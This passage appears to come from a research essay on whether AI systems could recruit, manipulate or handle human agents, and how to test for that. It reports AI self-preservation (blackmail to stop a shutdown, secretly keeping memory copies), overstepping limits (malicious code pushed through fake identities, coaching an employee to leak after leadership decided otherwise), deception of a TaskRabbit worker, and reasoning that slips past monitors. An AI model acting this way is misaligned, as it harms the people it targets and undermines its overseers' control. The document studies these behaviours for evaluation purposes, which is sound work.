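In nearly all of those experiments and scams, a person had decided that the model should win somebody's trust. A separate question is whether an AI system will enlist or pressure people when its instructions mention neither. The best-known early example is from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and invent an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

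According to the testers, a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model, so people overstate what happened when they say, as they often do, that an AI hired a human by itself. The model did come up with the lie on its own. The worker took no risk and had no secret to keep, and the job ended with one answer.

### Hiring in the open

An AI system may no longer need a researcher's help to find someone to run a small errand. It can post the job on a marketplace such as RentAHuman, which Mehta and Deshkumar studied, and wait for strangers to apply.

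Open hiring becomes recruitment when the work depends on who the worker is and on their keeping quiet. Paying a stranger to photograph a shop front is hiring, but paying the shop's night manager to photograph the safe and tell nobody is recruitment, even if the website and the fee are the same. Hiring can lead to recruitment, as it did for some of the Israelis who thought they had found ordinary work. An evaluator who only counted hires would miss this change, but could detect it by checking whether the system picked a worker because of their employer, asked for secrecy, or came back to the same person with a harder task.

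### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle planned to shut Claude down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude then threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown (Graves, 2026, *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*).

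Anthropic tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers, and most sometimes resorted to blackmail. Its original report, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), gave rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown. They acknowledged that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have made blackmail look like the expected next move. They knew of no such case in real use.

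The threat to Kyle is a form of compromise, the C in MICE. Coerced agents tend to do as little as they can, but cancelling one shutdown takes very little effort. The scenario therefore tests whether a model will make a threat, and provides almost no evidence about whether it could keep a resentful person working for months.

### Steering a coworker

A year later, some of the same researchers published a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). They put 14 models from six developers into simulated jobs and looked for serious misbehaviour, using Petri, a tool in which a second model plays everyone the tested model deals with. One of their cases is closer to recruitment than anything else in this literature.

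Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant called Atlas on a fictional safety team at Anthropic. It found an old test result suggesting that a model about to go on sale was much easier to misuse than the company planned to claim. It raised this with the evaluations lead, the team lead and finally the company's leadership, who said they had looked into it and were satisfied. Atlas accepted their decision. Then the model went on sale, the evaluations lead resigned and the old result disappeared from the shared drive.

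Atlas tried to email an outside audit team, but the company's systems blocked the message. It could read a channel shared with other AI companies but could not post there. In its hidden reasoning, it considered who might help, which corresponds to spotting and assessing in the recruitment cycle. Carlos had documents but had said he couldn't act. Jenny, a junior researcher, was "scared but possibly willing to act".

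Over the following messages, Atlas gave Jenny a link to evidence she would not have found herself and told her that researchers elsewhere were praising the misleading result. It said the link might soon stop working. When outside researchers began asking about the result, it told her that a question from her would fit naturally into their conversation. She said she could lose her job and probably get sued. Atlas replied that it was not asking her to be a whistleblower, but that if she acted, it would give her every document it had and she "wouldn't be alone". When she asked for help wording a post that would look like an innocent technical question, Atlas drafted it and she posted it.

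Several RASCLS principles are recognisable here, particularly scarcity, liking and the small first step. Jenny also knew the risk and disguised what she was doing, as a human agent would. But Atlas warned her about the legal danger, told her she was free to refuse and never hid what it was, and she often contacted it first. Lynch and colleagues saw moral conflict in Atlas's reasoning rather than cold calculation, and thought its concern about the test result was legitimate. They objected to its using a frightened employee to get around a decision by the people in charge.

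The case is weak evidence that a model can successfully enlist a person, because a model played Jenny and its instructions made her tentatively willing. It is better evidence that a model can come up with the idea, because the instructions forbade any character to suggest leaking. However, the outside channel was in plain view, and the system prompt told Atlas to "do the right thing, even when it's hard".

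How often this happens is unknown. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to score coaching, since each message can look reasonable on its own. They counted only the runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside the company, which happened in 9 of 260 runs across 13 models. Three of those nine runs were with Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.5 did it in none of its 20 runs, even though it produced the Jenny case, so this count can miss the behaviour that matters for recruitment. Zero out of 20 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 16 percent. The researchers warn against ranking models by these figures because they had adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models.

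In another of their simulations, an operator told Gemini 3.1 Pro to close down its work on a software project. The model first copied its memory files to a public blog and asked readers to make copies of their own. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it took down the request and secretly stored another copy. The model had no relationship with the readers it appealed to, but the purpose of the appeal was its own survival.

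### Pressure on a real maintainer

In July 2026, a model put pressure on a real person while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the model's hacking skills. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models were set a challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, a model took action against real people or organisations on the internet without being asked to. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

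In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

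The institute accepts part of the blame. It had left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it had not told the models to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to think no permitted solution existed, but the model also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. This proportion is not a rate of social engineering, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort and the runs were not independent. Later runs found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

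The table compares the four cases with recruitment.

| Case | Real person? | What the model wanted from them | Did they know the risk? | Continuing relationship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskRabbit worker | Yes | The answer to a CAPTCHA | There was none | No |
| Kyle | No | To cancel a shutdown | Yes, from the threat | No |
| Jenny | No | To raise a confidential matter outside the company | Yes | Yes, until she posted |
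| Software maintainer | Yes | To approve a code change | No, the model hid it | No |

Mythos 5 did some of a recruiter's early work with the maintainer. It found someone who controlled the access it needed, built cover identities and used several of them to fake social proof. But it tried to trick him, not recruit him. If he had approved the code, he would have helped unwittingly, with no secret to keep and no further tasks. Judging by the result, the attempt was also clumsy, though one maintainer is too few to estimate a success rate.

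### What the model knew about him

Mythos 5 may have thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, since in the incident it called the people it was targeting "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack by replaying the run in a simulation. The researchers stopped the replay just before the model submitted the code, then added facts to the model's summary of its work showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

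The model's reasons were poor. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported a conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training to complete tasks caused it, but they did not have the training data to check.

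In the replays, six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would do harm. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behavior was clear in only three of them. Even so, asking a model whether it would manipulate somebody is a bad way to predict its behavior.

The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four models did so in 1 percent or fewer. Some deliveries did not involve influencing a human reviewer first, so the rate of pressure on people could be lower than these figures.

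GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in the new scenarios but often continued one in the replays, probably because the replays began with most of the preparation already done. Similarly, a model that would never approach a recruitment target might continue handling someone another system had already recruited, particularly if it received only a summary of the relationship so far.

### Refusals and suspicions

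A model that never tries to recruit anyone may still be able to. FAR.AI's work on GPT-4o showed how quickly fine-tuning can remove refusals. Models also hold back for different reasons. In the institute's scenarios, when Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra did not complete an attack, their reasoning was mostly that it would be harmful or outside the task, while the reasoning of Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 was mostly about practical obstacles. A low score from the second group could rise once the obstacles disappeared or the models got better at overcoming them.

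Refusals also make ability hard to estimate from the attempts that remain. Suppose a model refuses to recruit in 95 of 100 scenarios, tries in five and succeeds in four. Its overall success rate is 4 percent, but its success rate when it tries is 80 percent, with a confidence interval from 38 to 96 percent. The 80 percent rate may also overstate the model's ability, because the five scenarios it attempted could have been the easiest.

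The other obstacle is that a model may notice the test, which can bias the result in either direction. It may treat people worse if it thinks they are simulated, or behave better than usual if it thinks somebody is checking its ethics. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of the institute's runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an ethics test in only 2 percent of runs, but it identified one 45 percent of the time when the researchers asked afterwards about the purpose of the run.

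Newer Anthropic models attacked far less and suspected an ethics test far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. Anthropic apparently disagrees, since XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company and the institute differ on whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

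The blackmail simulations provide more direct evidence. In the 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. By 2026 Anthropic had reported a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with noticing a test, according to Lynch and colleagues, the rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent, so test awareness had been lowering the measured rate. But 7 percent is much lower than the 2025 rates, which suggests that much of the improvement was real, provided the suppression worked fully.

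Models do not always behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. With so few runs, that difference is too small to be meaningful.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A recruiter system that behaved well only towards people it believed to be real would be dangerous to real people it mistook for simulated ones.

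### Would a misaligned system look for human helpers?

An AI system with a goal that its operators would block if they knew about it would have reason to enlist people. Software can't take some useful steps itself, such as passing an identity check, approving its own code or going somewhere in person, but a persuasive system can ask people to take them. The cases fit this pattern, since the models turned to people when they had no easy way forward themselves. In one simulated run where Mythos 5 gave up on an attack, its reasoning listed two obstacles that a hired stranger could have helped with: an email route it could not use and a CAPTCHA that stopped it from opening an account.

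One reply is that anyone who helps an AI system can also expose it. A maintainer stopped Mythos 5's code, and a suspicious member of the public opened the code in a secure environment. A system avoiding detection might therefore use technical methods instead, and rely on people less as its technical skills improved. This seems right for tasks that software can do, though the risk of exposure is smaller for a system that can replace one false identity with another.

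The motives in these cases also don't fully support the argument. The institute thinks Mythos 5 was trying to finish the task it had been given, and Atlas was trying to correct a safety claim. Neither had been quietly building a group of loyal people to use later. A defender of the argument can answer that helpers are useful for almost any goal, so a system doesn't need a sinister one to seek them. That makes occasional enlistment more plausible, but it isn't evidence that any system has planned to keep a human agent for months. Gemini's request for copies of its memory comes closest to a system seeking help for itself, but it happened in a simulation designed to find such behaviour.

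Graves's article suggests another reply, that a trusted system may not need secret agents. She worries about AI systems that summarise and rank reports for intelligence analysts. Such a system could steer decisions by leaving things out while the analysts believed they were doing their ordinary jobs. She compares such a system to Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who ran British intelligence's anti-Soviet section and so influenced how his colleagues understood the Soviets. Organisations have always coped with human advisers who have their own agendas, but an adviser is harder to catch if it also decides what evidence against its advice they see. If Graves is right, tests of recruitment would miss one of the more likely ways a misaligned system could get people to do what it wants.

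Developers may be able to train the behaviour away or catch it. Graves reports that training Claude on examples of good conduct barely helped, while training it on the reasons behind good conduct worked far better. Catching the behaviour may be harder. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A system that wrongly concluded that its target was only a character in an exercise could get past a monitor in the same way.

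## Who can stand in for the target

An evaluator cannot ethically have an AI system persuade an unsuspecting person to commit a crime, so the evaluator has to replace the target, the crime or both. An AI system that suspected its target was playing a part would therefore usually be right. The stand-in could be a paid volunteer, a trained role-player, an employee in a security exercise that the employer has authorised, or another language model. The same AI system would probably have a different success rate with each, and the rate means little without some idea of whether it is too high or too low.

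### Volunteers, role-players and employees

Paid volunteers have their own moods, friends and habits, and they can get bored and stop replying. They are also fairly cheap. Paying 200 volunteers $12 an hour to chat for 15 minutes a day over four weeks would cost $16,800. But they have little to lose, and they know that studies sometimes involve odd requests.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had each of 274 volunteers on that wage take part in one of three conversations with a model. In one, a version of MakeMePay with human listeners, the model tried to get money without naming a particular cause. Those who agreed named sums averaging $43 in one group and $61 in the other. It is hard to tell how much these sums reflect persuasion rather than people going along with an experiment.

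Beforehand, one group had watched a video about the history of AI, and the other had completed a tutorial in which they played the part of a language model in training. Across all three conversations, the odds of persuasion were 42 percent lower in the tutorial group, though the confidence interval runs from 4 to 65 percent. People with security clearances get warnings about recruiters, so they may be harder targets than untrained volunteers.

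An evaluator could make the approach less predictable by waiting. Volunteers could agree in January that somebody might contact them under a false identity before July, and by April many would have stopped expecting it. But a volunteer might mistake a real fraudster for part of the study, so the evaluator would have to offer a quick way to check.

Intelligence services train case officers on role-players, who act as foreign officials while the trainee assesses them and works up to a pitch. An AI system could do the same exercise. A role-player can agree to a fictional crime, and because the evaluator wrote the role-player's brief, the evaluator can easily check whether the recruiter found the motive hidden in it. The method takes a lot of work, since each role-player has to learn a part and keep it up for weeks. Role-players also know the scenario, so someone who has been told that the friendly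 consultant is a spy will be waiting for the pitch and risks nothing by agreeing to it.

It is also unclear whether a role-player's reactions are her own or those of the person she is playing. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), human targets were given values to act on instead of their own. The paper notes that they might still respond to emotion or authority, which have nothing to do with the assigned values. Similarly, a role-player briefed to play a suspicious man might say yes because she likes the recruiter.

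Small real stakes would make role-players better stand-ins. Suppose a role-player starts with $40, and agreeing to spy earns $10 more but carries a 30 percent chance of losing the $40. The expected loss of $12 exceeds the $10 gain, so on money alone the role-player should refuse, and a recruiter who gets a yes has overcome a small but real financial disincentive. The evaluator could also include contacts who never make a pitch, so that role-players have to work out who is recruiting them.

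Evaluators can test employees at work. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks and who reports them. With an employer's permission, an evaluator could have the AI system pose as a consultancy, like those behind the websites that the FBI seized, and ask staff for a decoy document. Because the employees would have real jobs to protect and would not know which message was the test, this kind of workplace exercise is the best of the four methods for measuring how many people reply to a first approach and how many report it.

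However, the exercise has to stop well before a pitch. An employee who offered to sell documents would reveal something the employer could hardly ignore, and the employee never agreed to take that risk. The evaluator should therefore give the employer only totals. The results still may not apply to other workplaces, because staff who are used to such exercises probably report more than most people would.

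### Simulated people

Using a language model to play the target costs very little, avoids the risk of harming a human target, and lets evaluators simulate a year of messages in an afternoon. Several research groups have compared simulated listeners with real ones, mostly on how their opinions change.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses replies from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had won a delta and one that had not, and asked eight models to play the original poster and judge each reply separately. Guessing would be right half the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59 percent of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, about 54 percent. Their Cohen's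 kappa scores were 0.178 and 0.079, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The models made opposite mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed with the real poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected about 62 percent of those that had succeeded. The instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. When the researchers asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it rejected about three quarters of the successful replies.

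Some of this disagreement comes from how the comparison was set up. The models were given no information about the poster beyond the post, and a person who was persuaded later in the thread counted as unpersuaded by the first reply. But one difference that would matter for recruitment is that replies relying only on emotion persuaded 42 percent of the real posters and, on average, 24 percent of the simulated ones. There were only about 60 such replies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, tests on a simulated Tom would underrate a recruiter who is good at sympathy.

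Giving the model a detailed description of the person may not help much. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 British participants read Reddit comments on three topics, then simulated each participant using their demographic and personality data. These details had no consistent effect on accuracy. Knowing the participant's real starting opinion was essential, and the models could not produce realistic starting opinions themselves. The models also changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts.

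An evaluator can give a simulated target a realistic state of mind on the first day, but by the second week the model simulating the target has made up its state of mind. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift", and it is a serious problem for a test that lasts months.

The largest comparison of people with simulated stand-ins concerns customer service, where the person wants something from the AI system. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play customers with the same 165 problems. The AI assistant succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers, which tended to be more polite and volunteer more information. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers told one model how to behave more like a human customer, its overall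 realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Errors of this size would compound over a recruitment cycle. If a target has to pass four steps and the true chance of passing each is 63.6 percent, about 16 percent of targets would pass all four. If simulated targets pass each step 77.8 percent of the time, about 37 percent would pass all four. The people in Zhou and colleagues' study were role-playing too, so even the 63.6 percent rate may not describe real customers.

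Simulated targets may not even put recruiters in the right order. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared five leading models with a "naive" persuader that only repeated a sentence saying the claim was true or false. The naive persuader ranked first of the six against one kind of simulated listener, second against another, and last against a third. In one case, repetition moved a simulated listener from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments had left it at 0.03.

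The listener that resisted repetition had a separate mathematical model of its beliefs, which the researchers updated after each message. A language model acting as judge rated its conversations about as human-like as those of real people (81 against 80 out of 100), while ordinary simulated listeners scored about 64. Despite the higher rating, it was barely better at predicting what particular people would end up believing (an average error of 0.143, compared with 0.145).

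Simulations are better at predicting whether an effect exists than how large it is. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews two large comparisons with human experiments, in which the correlations between simulated and real effects were roughly 0.85 and 0.5. In both, the models overestimated the size of the effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that simulated participants could recover the direction of an effect on how people rated news headlines, but not necessarily its size.

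None of these studies covers a secret or dangerous act, and researchers can't ethically collect human data on one. Evaluators therefore can't check simulated people against real ones at the step where they would most like to use them. Simulated people also have no life outside the chat. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which used simulated fraud victims, lists emotional reactions and actions taken elsewhere among the things that such victims reproduce poorly. A real person can talk to somebody else about their doubts, as Anna did before she helped the police catch Bardadim.

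Simulated targets are still useful for rehearsal. They can show that an AI system forgets a promise after 200 messages or makes a pitch to someone who has plainly threatened to report it. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many systems on simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

| Stand-in | What is realistic | What is lost | Cost | Likely error in the success rate |
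|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid volunteer | Feelings, friends and loss of interest | Personal risk and any illegal act | Modest, mostly pay | Too high for ordinary people, because the favour is harmless, but possibly too low for vulnerable ones |
| Trained role-player | A long relationship leading to a fictional crime | Surprise and serious consequences | High, because of the training and hours | Either way, depending on the brief |
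| Employee in an authorised exercise | Surprise, workplace rules and the option to report | Everything from the pitch onwards | Modest for the evaluator, but it uses the employer's time and the staff's goodwill | Fairly small for first replies, unknown for later steps |
| Simulated person | Length and exact repetition | Human emotion and a life outside the chat | Very low | Either way, depending on the model and its instructions |

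### What an ethics board can approve

A study may have to deceive any of the three human stand-ins. An ethics board allowed this in the seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues, in which volunteers trusted a disguised AI partner more than a human one. The volunteers consented knowing that the researchers could not tell them everything in advance. The board accepted the deception because the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, disclosure would have ruined the experiment, no honest alternative was feasible, and participants would hear the truth immediately afterwards and could have their data deleted.

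The researchers screened out people at risk of severe distress and allowed only text messages, with no links or contact outside the chat. Software searched the messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant read the conversations twice a day. A moderate warning would pause both chats and prompt a phone call the same day to offer the participant a chance to withdraw. A severe warning would end the participant's involvement at once and prompt a referral for counselling. No participant triggered either response.

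Even so, one participant said after the reveal, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Debriefing corrects the false belief, but the participant still loses the friend. Gressel and colleagues kept the study to seven days partly to limit attachment, but a test of handling would need to run much longer. It would also need to ensure that participants understood the debriefing. Akbulut and colleagues required participants to go through a video, a written explanation and a comprehension quiz at the end.

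Stopping rules can bias a recruitment test. If the evaluator removes people who become distressed, the study may lose the people the AI system influenced most. Counting them as ordinary dropouts would make the system look weaker than it is, so the evaluator should report them separately.

### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView without telling its users. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their summary of the results, reports that they commented on 1,061 posts and analysed 478, leaving out posts that were later deleted. For some replies, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. These personalised replies won a delta, the forum's marker for a changed view, 18 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for replies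 without the personal details and 3 percent for comments by human users.

The researchers argued that experiments with paid volunteers may not reflect real life because the volunteers know they are being observed. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they also said that people use the forum to ask for opposing arguments and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. They thought that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. The university also defended the project at first, saying that it yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal.

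The forum's moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the accounts had used false identities. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators also said that the ethics committee had approved values-based arguments and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it.

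A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The lead researcher received a formal warning. The team later apologised, maintained that it had acted in good faith, and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

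The researchers had a point that consenting volunteers can't be fully surprised. But they could have asked the moderators without alerting every member, and the moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. The moderators might well have refused, but that was a poor reason not to ask.

The scientific gain was also smaller than the percentages suggest, because the researchers compared the best of 16 AI drafts with whatever human users happened to write. More importantly for recruitment, awarding a delta is an even smaller sacrifice than giving away £1 of a study bonus. The experiment used real targets but measured a trivial act instead of a risky one, so it would have revealed little about recruitment even if everyone had consented.

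### The people a study has to exclude

Fraudsters look for the people ethics boards protect. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed looked for victims who were lonely and eager for connection. If Wilder is right that spies often act during a personal crisis, a recruiter would also look for people in serious trouble. An ethics board is right to forbid asking someone close to bankruptcy to keep a secret and do a stranger a favour, because the request could make that person's trouble worse. But a test without such people will mostly measure how well the AI system does with those least likely to agree.

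Gressel and colleagues treat their result as a conservative estimate, because university volunteers probably know more about technology than most fraud victims do. That is plausible, but the university setting probably also made participants more likely to agree. Nobody knows which of these opposing effects is larger, so the result can't serve as a minimum.

One partial remedy is to measure how responses vary within the range a board will allow. Suppose volunteers rate their loneliness from 0 to 10, and the study admits only those who score 6 or less. Compliance with a harmless request might rise in a straight line from 5 percent at zero to 17 percent at six, or it might start at 6 percent and grow by a fifth with each point, reaching 18 percent at six. These two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point over that range, and no study of a few hundred people could tell them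 apart. At ten, however, the first predicts 25 percent and the second 37 percent.

An evaluator who publishes a figure for very lonely people should therefore give the range and say which assumption produces each end of it. Even that range may be too narrow, because people might hardly respond to a recruiter until a crisis makes them desperate. Results from mildly lonely people would then not predict how desperate people respond. Lonely volunteers may also differ from others in ways that affect the result, such as having more free time to chat.

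Grievance is easier to study because an evaluator can create a small one. Volunteers could work together on an online task for a week, and their supervisor could give a $5 bonus to some of them at random. A recruiter from a rival team, either the AI system or a human, would then ask each volunteer for the group's notes. If the AI system did much better with the people who had missed the bonus, and the human recruiter did not, that would be evidence that the system can find and use a grievance. Afterwards the evaluator would explain the deception and pay everyone the $5. Losing $5 is very different from losing a career, but random assignment would show that the grievance caused the difference in results.

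People who have already been through recruitment or fraud could help without facing another attempt. Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims, and accepted only people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. Such interviews can't measure a success rate, because they leave out people who refused the recruiter or scammer, but they could help an evaluator write more realistic briefs for role-players. A former victim could also read a role-player's conversations and mark where a desperate person would have reacted differently.

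## Scoring recruitment stage by stage

No published test covers the whole process from an AI system's first message to a stranger through weeks of secret work by that person. Several benchmarks cover parts of this process. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) has 110 single prompts in five levels of difficulty, from direct emotional manipulation to long plans that include financial grooming and calming the victim's suspicions. *HRGuard* (2026) turns scenarios of the harder kind into 1,000 scripted five-turn conversations. Both are useful for checking whether a system will help a manipulator, but neither tests the system on a real person.

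*Talk2AI* (2026) had real people discuss one topic with the same model over four weeks. It criticises earlier research for often measuring attitude change only once, at the end. But it studies persuasion and trust, and leaves out most of a handler's job. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) calls for benchmarks that involve lasting relationships and measure outcomes such as whether someone complies with a request.

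The proposed design below combines methods from published research. Nobody has tried it, and all the results in the worked examples are invented.

### A harmless secret

Suppose volunteers join a three-month online puzzle league. They play in teams, and each team keeps private notes. When they sign up, they agree that somebody may contact them under a false identity. Each player starts with $40, which the rules say they will lose if the organisers catch them passing notes to another team. A recruiter then tries to get a team's notes from one of its members. At the end, the evaluator explains the deception and pays everyone the full $40.

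The players have a secret they could give away, teammates they could betray and organisers they could tell about the recruiter. They don't have to answer the recruiter, whereas Gressel and colleagues required participants to chat with both partners every day. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure how many people would have stopped replying in the fragile early phase.

| Step | What the evaluator records |
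|---|---|
| Spotting | The share of players the recruiter picks who can really open the notes |
| Assessing | The recruiter's forecast of who will agree, refuse or report, compared with what they do |
| Developing | Whether the player replies, is still writing after two weeks, and grants a small request |
| Recruiting | Whether the player agrees to send notes every week and tell nobody, and can describe the arrangement correctly |
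| Handling | Whether genuine notes are still arriving four weeks later |
| Transferring or ending | Whether the player works for a new handler, or stops when asked and keeps the secret |

Each request should take more effort than the last. The first could be for the team's practice times, the next for a single old page of notes, and the last for new notes every week. Akbulut and colleagues used a similar series in their policy studies. People who agreed to sign a petition could then write a statement supporting it, and those who donated could give up their bonus in steps of 10 percent. Several requests let an evaluator see how far each person went, while a single request shows only whether they agreed.

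### Turning Burkett's questions into scores

Because the evaluator writes some of the notes, it knows what each player could have reported and can score each of Burkett's five questions about an agent's behaviour as a fraction. The last column gives the results for one imaginary player.

| Question | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does he disclose his sources? | Reports that name the true source, out of all reports | 8 of 10 |
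| Does he limit his subjects? | Subjects he reports on, out of those the handler asks about | 5 of 5 |
| Does he admit ignorance? | Honest answers of "I don't know", out of all questions he can't answer | 4 of 5 |
| Does he provide incriminating material? | Items he sends that could cost him the $40, out of those the handler requests | 1 of 5 |
| Does he follow directions? | Directions he carries out, out of all reasonable ones | 9 of 10 |

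The five scores average 0.74, which looks respectable even though the person refuses nearly everything that carries a risk, so the evaluator should publish the scores separately. Someone also has to judge which directions were reasonable, since Tolkachev ignored some of the CIA's directions and was often right to do so. Raters who don't know whether a human or an AI system gave each direction could make that judgment.

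Burkett expects a person to become more productive and more cautious after recruitment, because the officer has trained them and tasks them more directly. A handler has only partly succeeded if the player produces twice as many notes but grows careless, so the evaluator should track mistakes as well as output.

Ten weekly scores from one player are much weaker evidence than one score from each of ten players. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) found that the best predictor of a person's rating of a session with an AI was often their rating of the previous session. An evaluator who treated each weekly score as independent would be far too confident in the results.

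### Four kinds of recruiter

The evaluator randomly assigns each player to an AI system alone, a trained human, a trained human with AI help, or a stranger who offers money without trying to befriend them.

Without the money-only group, an AI system could get credit for what the payment did. In *It's All About the Benjamins*, Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011) offered people at home money to download and run a program, without telling them what it did or giving them a way to tell that it was harmless. Of those who viewed the task, 22 percent ran the program for one cent and 43 percent for a dollar. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, 46 percent of participants installed an app for their AI partner after a week of daily conversation. The groups and requests were very different, so these figures do not show how a week of conversation compares with a dollar. But it is better to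 check whether a small payment would work as well before running a long recruitment experiment.

Listings on the RentAHuman marketplace give a rough guide to a starting price. Mehta and Deshkumar classed 12 of them as reconnaissance or verification, and the median pay for those was $10.

Suppose the true results for every 10,000 players approached were as follows.

| Recruiter | Agree | Still working after four weeks | Report the approach | Human hours |
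|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of money only | 30 | 3 | 25 | 100 |
| AI system alone | 24 | 12 | 10 | 200 |
| Trained human | 40 | 28 | 4 | 20,000 |
| Trained human with AI help | 44 | 30 | 4 | 9,000 |

The offer of money would beat the AI system if the evaluator stopped at agreement, but four weeks later the AI system has four times as many people working. The humans with AI help keep only two more people than the humans without it, but they get 3.3 lasting recruits per 1,000 hours instead of 1.4. That would be a large gain for a service with too few officers, but worth little to one with plenty of officers and only five possible targets.

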